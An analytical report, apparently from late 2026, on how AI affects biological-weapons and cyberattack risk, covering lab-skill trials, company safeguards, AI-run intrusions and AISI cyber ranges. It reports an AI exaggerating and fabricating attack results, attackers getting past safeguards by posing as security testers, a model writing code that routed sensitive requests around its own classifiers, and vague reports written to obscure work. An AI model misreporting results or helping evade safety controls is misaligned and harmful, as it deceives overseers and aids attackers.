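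Leaving an experiment to an AI agent would still be risky, even with the models of late 2026. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. They then scored each agent's choice against about 20 criteria based on what the scientists had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the weakest of the five agents met 18.4%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Often, a one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge.

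It usually takes an expert to supply that hint. Aum's biologists were stuck at this point. The scores may understate the agents' judgement, since a laboratory's actual decision is seldom the only sensible one and each agent had a single try at each task. Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, also uses it to attract partners. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, a November 2026 announcement of a set of 100 routine tasks, identifies another weakness in older tests, which use charts and images that scientists selected for publication. That selection may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous pictures of ordinary laboratory work.

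### The dispute over hands-on skill

In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments put too much trust in tacit knowledge as a barrier to making biological weapons. A company that assumes only years of lab work can teach someone to make a virus will judge its chatbot safe however good the chatbot's instructions are. They think this creates a false sense of security and makes the use of biological weapons more likely.

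They support the argument with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist, evidently Anders Breivik, who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive. From this case and past efforts to write down how to produce viruses, they list what a technical project needs to succeed, and argue that a language model can put these things into words. They also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They report that the models gave accurate guidance, and conclude that such models can already guide a motivated person to develop a biological weapon.

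The opposing view was common when those models were new. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded in December 2024 that public language models did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond that of internet access. It cited the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an American advisory body, which had said in January 2024 that the models provided no new information. Both judgements concern models that are now old. The tests by Zhang and colleagues are also evidence against the paper's conclusion as it applies to planning, because novices with chatbots and the internet did far better than novices with the internet alone.

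Breivik's case fits the RAND argument poorly. He worked in chemistry, which Danzig considered easier to learn from instructions than biology, and he had no AI. If a determined amateur can learn difficult laboratory work from written sources, tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than people assumed, but AI is also less necessary for overcoming it.

The dispute mixes two claims that the laboratory trial helps to separate. The first is that experts exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill. The trial partly supports this. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it takes hands-on skill, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Rodriguez and colleagues add that wrong advice was also a barrier. The second claim is that models already guide motivated people to a weapon. The trial gives this little support, since participants with better models than those of 2024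 rarely finished even a simplified version of the work.

A defender of the RAND view could fairly reply that paid volunteers have less drive than a fanatic and that eight weeks is a short time. These points would be more persuasive if someone had followed the models' instructions and produced a harmless equivalent, because a reader's judgement that instructions are accurate does not show that a novice could carry them out. The disagreement should narrow as advice improves. If novices with accurate advice still fail in the lab, hands-on skill is the bottleneck. If they mostly succeed, Brent and McKelvey were right about the source of the danger, though they expected it too soon.

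### Anthropic's thresholds and safeguards

AI companies have to decide how to protect a new model before the dispute is settled. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with existing chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns help with novel ones. The company treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Treating a model as having reached a threshold is a precaution, and it takes less evidence than showing that the model has reached it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), tests showed that the company's 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a skilled user do dangerous research, so its safeguards mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance for newer models, which can help with complex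 research. It therefore released some of them, most notably Claude Fable 5, with restrictions on a wide range of biological questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses.

Anthropic had gone further in June, in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the models' abilities and risks. Anthropic stated there that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because a model can help a capable group a great deal without making a new kind of weapon feasible, so the judgment depends heavily on where a company sets its threshold.

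Trials with novices are weak evidence about well-resourced attackers, who can gain far more from the same advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises the chance of success at the planning step from 50% to 90%. For a novice with a 1% chance of completing all the other steps, the overall chance of success rises from 0.5% to 0.9%. For a group with a good laboratory and a 50% chance on the other steps, it rises from 25% to 45%. A large state programme probably employs good planners already, so it would start near 90% on planning and gain little. The biggest gain would go to a group that has money and a laboratory but lacks a particular specialist, a description that roughly fits Aum.

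### Five cases involving trained scientists

Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. The company believes no AI firm had published such cases before. It withholds the names of the institutions and countries and does not claim any of the scientists meant harm.

| The work | What Claude contributed | How far safeguards stopped it |
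|---|---|---|
| A grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Later, editing of research documents, and code for a platform that gave scientists access to AI models | Classifiers blocked the original requests, and the platform sent such requests to other companies' models |
| A plan to study how bird flu adapts to mammals | Data analysis, ideas for studies and editing, over several weeks | Classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
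| A grant application on how a family of poxviruses evades immunity | A complete draft from Opus 5 in about an hour | They did not block it |
| A catalogue of animal venoms, and software to redesign their components | Help in building both | They largely let it through |
| The redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Research help, and progress reports that the researcher asked Claude to keep vague | They largely let it through |

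All five have plausible peaceful purposes. Knowing how bird flu adapts to mammals could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early. The poxvirus application focused on weakening the virus, and the venom project sought painkillers and antidepressants. The same results could guide someone who wanted to cause harm.

Trained scientists know how to describe their work, and their questions sound much the same whatever they intend. Anthropic argues that open malice usually marks an unsophisticated user, because a capable one hides it. A scientist may not even know what the work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive science. In such a programme, the people who direct the research intend harm, but the researchers who question the model may not, so their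 tone will not reveal the misuse.

Anthropic relied on context instead. In the first case, the application presented the work as civilian but placed it at a military research institute. In the fifth, the researcher wanted the identities of the toxin and viral proteins obscured. These are reasons for suspicion, though a scientist might also be vague to protect unpublished work.

An outsider can infer less about the users' intentions from their efforts to hide. Users in these cases disguised their location or got access through resellers because Anthropic does not offer its service where they work, so a cancer researcher in the same country would have to do the same. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

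The cases also don't show how much Claude added. Anthropic calls Claude's help with the bird flu work mainly clerical. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a scientist a good deal of time, but nobody knows how well these groups would have done with other software or their own professional staff. The company says it does not take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the cases "provide evidence of capability", but in Anthropic's report that remark refers to evaluations, not the cases. The cases are better evidence of demand than of capability, because they show that scientists doing sensitive work for states want American models enough to evade controls.

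### What the safeguards can stop

Anthropic's classifiers worked best on the dangers they were built for. They blocked the virus work in the first case and kept the bird flu researcher on older models. They mostly let the venom and toxin projects through, because they are designed to stop novices from reaching known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A classifier strict enough to catch those projects would also block many people developing medicines.

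One company's blocks also have limited effect when other companies are more permissive. In the first case, the platform's developer built a test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The ban slightly increased the effort an attacker needed and left the chance of success almost unchanged.

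Evidence from novices also suggests that the safeguards of 2025 were weak. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with chatbots gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. This is weaker evidence than a successful test of bypassing the safeguards, but they also found no significant increase in responses that mentioned refusals. They suggest that plausible but wrong answers may hinder an attacker more than refusals do, because an attacker who is refused knows to look elsewhere. However, deliberately giving wrong answers would endanger honest users, who might act on them in a laboratory or a hospital.

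Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities is through trusted access: checking who users are and where they work, and keeping enough data to detect abuse. Careful DNA suppliers check their customers in a similar way. Trusted access would exclude anonymous novices and resellers fairly well. It would be less effective against a state programme, which can provide its scientists with a respectable institution, a civilian project and a real identity. It also does nothing to prevent the misuse of open-weight models.

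### MI5's warning

In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that of all the ways people might misuse AI, he gave the most weight to its potential to change the stakes on existing or new biological weapons. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he added that this was "not yet realised".

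Answering questions, McCallum described two dangers. If safeguards fail, AI could give dangerous knowledge to fairly unskilled people, such as terrorists who have wanted chemical or biological weapons for 25 years and found them hard to get. AI could also generate new pathogens. These dangers correspond closely to Anthropic's two thresholds, although McCallum was talking about terrorists and Anthropic's cases involve professional scientists.

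McCallum's speech shows what MI5 worries about most, but it contains no new evidence on biology. He said his officers had caught terrorists trying to use AI for reconnaissance and attack methods, but he gave no example of one using it to make a pathogen. He may know of secret cases, though the head of a security service also has professional reasons to stress threats. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reports that a new AI Threat Assessment Centre at MI5 is meant to "separate the bluster from the realities", in McCallum's words. The centre can use intelligence about real suspects, which public trials with volunteers cannot include.

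His first danger depends on safeguards failing, but few novices in the laboratory trial completed the work even though the trial ran without safety classifiers. For people of low skill in 2025, the quality of the advice and their ability to act on it mattered more than whether a classifier would have stopped them. As the advice improves, preventing misuse will depend more on safeguards, and open-weight models without them will pose a greater risk.

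## AI agents in real computer intrusions, 2025 to 2026

Hacking takes place on computers, so an AI agent can carry out the steps itself, whereas the novices in the biology trial had to carry out a chatbot's advice by hand. The target's response also shows within seconds whether a step has worked. An intruder typically scouts a network for weak points, breaks in through one, collects passwords, moves on to other machines and copies out what he wants. Doing this well used to take skilled people, who could handle only a few targets at a time. In three intrusions disclosed between November 2025 and November 2026, AI agents did much of this work.

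### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude model write and run programs. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

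*Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the attackers got around Claude's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm testing defences. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the operation on its own. Its work ranged from reconnaissance to copying out data, according to passages quoted in Piscitello's *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign*.

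People still chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. Anthropic found that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, such as by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

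The share of work done by AI gives a rough upper limit on how much labour the group saved. If staff time was the only constraint, the same staff could handle five times as many targets with AI doing 80% of the work (1 ÷ 0.2), and ten times as many with AI doing 90%. The real gain was probably smaller, because checking the agent's false claims takes time and an agent runs many steps that a person would have skipped.

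AI lowered the campaign's labour cost per target, which is part of c in the payoff rule, and let the group work faster and on more targets at once. It did much less to lower the skill required. Anthropic later wrote that the campaign was distinguished by the software its operators had built around the model to link the stages of an attack, and building such software takes expertise. The chance of punishment was probably already low, since governments seldom arrest their own spies. But using a hosted model made the group's activity visible to the company running it, and Anthropic detected the campaign by monitoring its own service.

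Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. The company named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that would have let other defenders check it. It also corrected the attack's speed in its announcement from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The group relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools, which already automate a good deal, so AI's marginal contribution was smaller than 80 to 90%. How much smaller is unknown, because Anthropic did not compare the campaign with one run on those tools alone.

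### The breach of Mexican government agencies

The second intrusion ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Nearly everything known about it comes from Gambit Security, a cybersecurity company that recovered forensic material from the attack. According to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, Gambit delayed publishing its full report until 10 April to give the victims more time to respond.

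The full report is the best source for the scale, because the early news accounts described an investigation still under way. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), a database entry from February, reports that the theft ended in January. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal* (2026) summarises the April findings as at least nine public bodies, hundreds of internal systems, 150 gigabytes of data and 195 million citizen records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so many of them must appear more than once, or the files must include people who have died or emigrated. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026) lists tax, health, electoral and civil registry data among the stolen records.

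Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers in a breach of nine Mexican agencies, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. The attacker had posed as a participant in a bug bounty programme, in which organisations pay outsiders to report flaws. He used a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to analyse what he stole. TechNadu's *Claude Code Weaponized in Mexican Government Cyberattack, Exposing Roughly 195 Million Identities* quotes Gambit as concluding that AI "functioned as the operational team".

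That description understates how much the attacker did himself. He sent Claude more than 1,000 prompts and mixed manual techniques with automated ones, so he directed the work much more closely than the operators of GTG-1002 did. By the same arithmetic as before, a 75% share would let one person do the work of four at most. Most reports describe a single hacker, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions* refers to a small group. If there were three of them, the work done per person would be a third as much.

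In this case, AI most changed how much labour the attack took and how many agencies one operator could handle at once. SC Media reports that the operator also moved faster than human security teams could. The chance of success on any single system may have changed less, because the agencies were already easy targets. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies* names outdated security practices as a significant factor.

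How much skill AI replaced is harder to determine, because nobody has published a test of what the attacker could do without it. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of how hackers use AI, found that their sophistication varied widely with what they already knew. Using commercial models also left records of the attacker's prompts with AI companies, but those records can't prevent a theft if the companies read them only after the data has been taken.

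### Google's discovery of automated attacks

In May 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) described the first confirmed case of its kind. A zero-day exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The criminals planned a mass campaign, but their own errors probably spoiled it. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that, as of early September, Google's analysts had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets.

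On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers had crossed "a significant threshold". The group had found a system it calls exploit_agent on a server its operator had left open to the internet. The system turned security fixes into attacks.

When a software maker publishes a patch for a flaw, anyone can compare the new code with the old to see where the flaw was. The flaw is then called an n-day, meaning a fix exists but many machines haven't installed it. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that AI suits the work of finding flaws from patches because it has much less material to read than when searching for an unknown flaw. One AI system watched popular web software for patches, worked out what each one had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it without waiting for a person's approval.

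Comments in the code were in Russian, and data on the server suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a group or a state.

Some coverage claimed more than Google had shown. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) described an attack with no human involved at any stage, but the sentence it quotes from Google covers only finding and exploiting flaws, not choosing targets or using what the attack yields. Although the server held stolen data, NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google gave no number of victims and did not establish that the system's own exploits had obtained the data. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that a comment in a configuration file called the system a "pilot".

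Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, went further in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, describing the case as the first in which her team had seen someone automate the whole sequence, up to gaining unauthorised access to organisations. She is in a position to know, but outsiders can't yet check her claim.

If the system works as Google describes, attacking each extra target takes almost no human labour, and the person launching the attack needs no skill, though somebody skilled had to design the system. Attackers still have to build the system, run the models and deal with whatever it steals.

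### What attackers gain from speed

Attackers who exploit a flaw sooner after its patch is released find more unpatched machines, and the gain is larger when owners install updates quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the remaining unpatched machines are patched every 30 days. An attacker who needs four days to build an exploit finds 91% of machines still vulnerable, so cutting the delay to an hour adds only about a tenth more targets. If half are patched every two days instead, only 25% are still vulnerable after four days, and cutting the delay to an hour gives the attacker about four times as many targets. Automation therefore increases exposure most for organisations that patch quickly, because those that patch slowly were already easy targets.

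In August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in print-management software from the Australian company PaperCut. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that the campaign began four days after the flaws were disclosed and hit hundreds of organisations. The attackers probably used AI to build exploits and assemble a list of targets, and they took only minutes to go from first gaining access to controlling a network.

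Google also acknowledged that such tools currently "trade stealth for velocity", because they produce conspicuous traffic and leave traces in code. The loss of stealth matters only if defenders can act on an alert in time. If a security team needs 24 hours to respond, an agent that copies the data within three hours still succeeds, even if it is certain to trigger an alert. But a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year needs to remain undetected. This may limit the use of fast agents for long espionage operations until they become harder to detect, which Google expects to happen.

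Triggering an alert also raises the chance of capture, q, only if the traces lead police to someone they can arrest. An easily detected attack from a country that protects its hackers may barely change q.

### Google's monthly counts

Google's statistics on exploited flaws give a broader view than single cases, but they don't show whether each attacker used AI. The first two rows below come from ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, and the third is calculated by subtraction.

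| Newly exploited flaws per month | 2025 average | January to August 2026 average |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | 2.5 | 7 |

N-days account for 4.5 of the 7.5 increase, or 60%. This fits the theory that AI helps attackers most with flaws that others have already found. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) quotes Google's researchers as saying only that it is "possible" attackers find AI useful for this.

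Much of the rise in zero-days came from August, which had 22. The other seven months averaged about nine a month, compared with 11 for all eight, and that is barely above the average for 2025. Google warns that a few campaigns or a cluster of disclosures can move the monthly figures, since attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

Defenders' own AI may account for some of the growth in n-days. Attackers learn something from every disclosure, and monthly disclosures more than doubled between January and August, to 10,740. Finding a flaw helps defenders in the long run, but it can help attackers more until defenders install the fix. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers exploited it within four days of publication. Five more groups followed within a week. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities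 More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* reports that Google considers such cases an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

### The FBI's warning about ARTEX

People who lack the expertise to build a system like exploit_agent can still copy one. On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents through the stages of an intrusion. Its developer released it in July for penetration testing (in which a security firm breaks into a client's network with permission), but criminals and spies were using it by August.

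Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours. The FBI judged that ARTEX lets small groups run several campaigns at once and is particularly good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* quotes the FBI as saying that people with "minimal technical expertise" can use the program for complex attacks.

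The known results suggest that ARTEX increases the number of attempts more than each attempt's chance of success. In October, attackers who had compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise tried to get into its customers' Microsoft accounts. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* clarifies that they attempted to sign in at more than 2,250 organisations, although some reports imply that they got into that many. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised organisations, or about 7% of those targeted.

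The Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda reportedly used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The number compromised is less certain. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* repeats a claim that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days, but that count may include organisations it attacked without entering.

An attacker who has a 5% chance of getting into each target and can try only ten by hand will usually get into one or none. If an AI agent lets him try 200 in the same time, he can expect ten successes, even if his attacks are no better. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed problems, "just with much greater speed and scale".

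ARTEX also shows the limits of safeguards at any one company, because it has no model of its own and can connect to many. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose cheap Chinese models from the DeepSeek Flash family, which had no observable guardrails when users framed the work as penetration testing. The developer withdrew ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies and a paid edition still circulate.

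### The price of machine labour

When agents replace hackers, the attacker pays for computing instead of skilled labor. In September, Google still listed the cost of the best models as one of the main barriers to criminal use. Some criminals avoid this cost by stealing access. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, handled several cases in 2026 in which intruders ran up AI bills on a victim's account. Some bills exceeded $100,000 in a day, and the largest reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse.

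Underground shops resell such access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge. An attack that used ten million tokens (a hypothetical figure) would cost $1 to $250, less than most experts earn in a day. Amazon's decoy computers recorded ARTEX agents in October and November. The company described one operation that used stolen keys to AI models to run its search for more keys. Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved on other systems, and GTG-1002's experience gives reason to distrust such claims.

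The payoff rule leaves out the cost to the victims of these thefts. The attacker's labour is cheaper partly because someone else pays the bill, so c can fall even when the cost of running the models stays the same.

### Who reports these intrusions

Most of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* announces the November findings and promotes the company's AI defence product in the same few paragraphs. Gambit is a security vendor. Anthropic's interests are mixed, because its disclosure was embarrassing but also advertised what its model could do.

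The FBI has no product to promote, though it also relied on private researchers for some of its figures. In South Korea, police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, carried out mostly with ARTEX. Arrests are better evidence than a company's attribution because prosecutors will have to prove their case in court. They also show that attackers who use AI can still be caught.

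Google's Mandiant took a calmer view in its March 2026 annual report, declining to call 2025 a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". This makes GTG-1002 look like an exception in 2025, though it doesn't contradict the November findings, which concern a later period.

Anthropic has reported many more cases since then. Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, links 37 numbered groups to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, compared with one for the 2025 espionage report. The September report is also the source of the five biology cases, so the 37 may not all be hackers. The count also rises when the company looks harder or writes a broader report, and it is a poor guide to how much damage each group did.

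Investigators also mostly see careless attackers. The operator of exploit_agent left a server exposed, and GTG-1002 used a company's hosted model. Suppose, hypothetically, that investigators discover half of careless intrusions but only one in twenty careful ones. If they find 90 careless and ten careful cases, the true numbers are 180 and 200, so careful intrusions are the majority. This bias may partly explain the finding that AI tools are noisy, because quiet tools are less likely to end up in a report.

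### Why theft and extortion attract most of the effort

Stealing data for money suits current agents because, as with fraud, a thief with thousands of targets can tolerate errors that would ruin a single large attack. Errors are common. After two patches for the programming language PHP appeared on 21 October, hundreds of exploits that did not work, probably written by AI, circulated online. A criminal loses little by trying an exploit that might not work, but defenders have to check every one.

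Theft also takes little time inside the network, so it matters less if an agent's activity is easy to detect. Extortion suits agents even better. An extortionist has to reveal himself to demand payment, so he only needs to stay unnoticed until he has taken the data or locked the machines. He also doesn't need to find a buyer for what he steals, because the victim pays him.

Thieves also steal more when they can easily repeat an attack. The South Korean group took about 8.2 million records, and Google found a single server holding more than 23,800 stolen passwords and access keys. A saboteur with one important target gains much less from being able to repeat attacks easily.

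Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced governments keep an edge in long, sophisticated operations, and that AI is lowering the barriers mainly for ordinary criminals. If he is right, the number of attackers would grow most among those who want money, rather than among states, which have other motives.

### When a rise in crime becomes a catastrophe

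As with shootings and bombings, hacking could increase greatly without any single catastrophe. If AI led to 10,000 extra intrusions in a year and each cost its victim $200,000, the total loss would be $2 billion, but each intrusion would fall far below California's $1 billion threshold. The losses would also fall on different organisations at different times, so insurers, repair firms and neighbouring hospitals could absorb some of them.

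Attackers stole 195 million records in the Mexican breach, which was a single campaign. The harm would reach $1 billion if it averaged a little over $5 per record. But the $1 billion threshold refers to property damage, and copying a record leaves the original in place. The published accounts of the three intrusions report no deaths.

Many small crimes could become one catastrophe if the victims depended on the same software or supplier. A break-in at a power or water system could also endanger lives directly, and a program that spread by itself could reach victims its author had never chosen. The ConnectWise attack is a modest example of an attack through a shared supplier. If each shutdown cost $500,000, a figure invented for illustration, shutting down all 2,250 organisations the attackers tried to enter would have caused more than $1.1 billion in damage. Shutting down only the 162 they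 are known to have entered would have caused $81 million.

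## Restricted release of the strongest hacking models, and the risk to power and water systems

Criminals who use ARTEX mostly run it on cheap models that anyone can obtain. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to keep much stronger hacking abilities from them by giving people who defend computer systems access first.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to offer to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the first partners with access. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

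Anthropic said it restricted the model's release because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human steering. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

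Some critics called the restriction overblown or a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. XBOW, a company that tests clients' security by attacking it, had ten experts assess Mythos Preview and judged it "a major advance". But XBOW found that giving OpenAI's GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. If so, restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a smaller lead than the models' peak abilities would suggest.

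OpenAI restricted the advanced hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra rather than the whole model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only vetted users get the fuller abilities.

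OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so the company made a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on them, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and exploited both. These results are for the special-access version of Astra, not the one ordinary customers use.

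Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, was more reserved. It concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with the Critical level, both of whose tests refer to hardened targets. The two companies may have tried different targets, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning.

Anthropic's approach in April did not need a filter to tell attackers from defenders, but it kept the public from using the model for ordinary work. OpenAI's approach lets the public use Astra for that work, but an attacker who gets past the safeguards can use the full model. Anthropic has since moved towards graded access, introducing three tiers on 6 October for qualifying security professionals, with fewer blocks than the public versions have.

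### The Last Ones, a simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the models can attack without harming anyone. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Unlike a set of separate puzzles, a range tests whether a model can carry out a long plan.

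AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

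Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, the average of the two results, the newer one would still succeed at least three more times than the older one in about 13% of such comparisons. A small gain in reliability at each step is also enough to raise completions from three in ten to six in ten. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need to succeed at each step 96.3% of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and 98.4% of the time to finish six.

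Spending more money on computing also improves a model's performance. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which introduced the range, found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no extra skill needed from the person running the model.

The Last Ones is easier than a real attack in several ways. The model starts inside the network, and the designers made sure there was a route to the end. No one is defending the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access.

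### Zero Energy, a harder range

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range with stronger protection and no planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts it completed, and that a technical fault stopped a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

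The typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limits of the test. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff or AI watching for intruders, and one important Windows defence was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. Unlike most real companies' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services.

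The lack of human defenders matters most because the newer models have not clearly become stealthier. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. An attacker who needs 15 hours may do well on an unmonitored network but badly on one where staff respond within an hour.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

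OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that OpenAI had since released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. These controls address the concern about OpenAI's own customers, but they do not help once someone releases an equally capable model without them.

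### Defenders first

The case for restricted release is that attackers can use a software flaw only until someone repairs it. If defenders get a strong model months before attackers do, they can find and repair the flaws the attackers would have found. In the payoff rule, this lowers p, the attacker's chance of success, even after he gets the same model.

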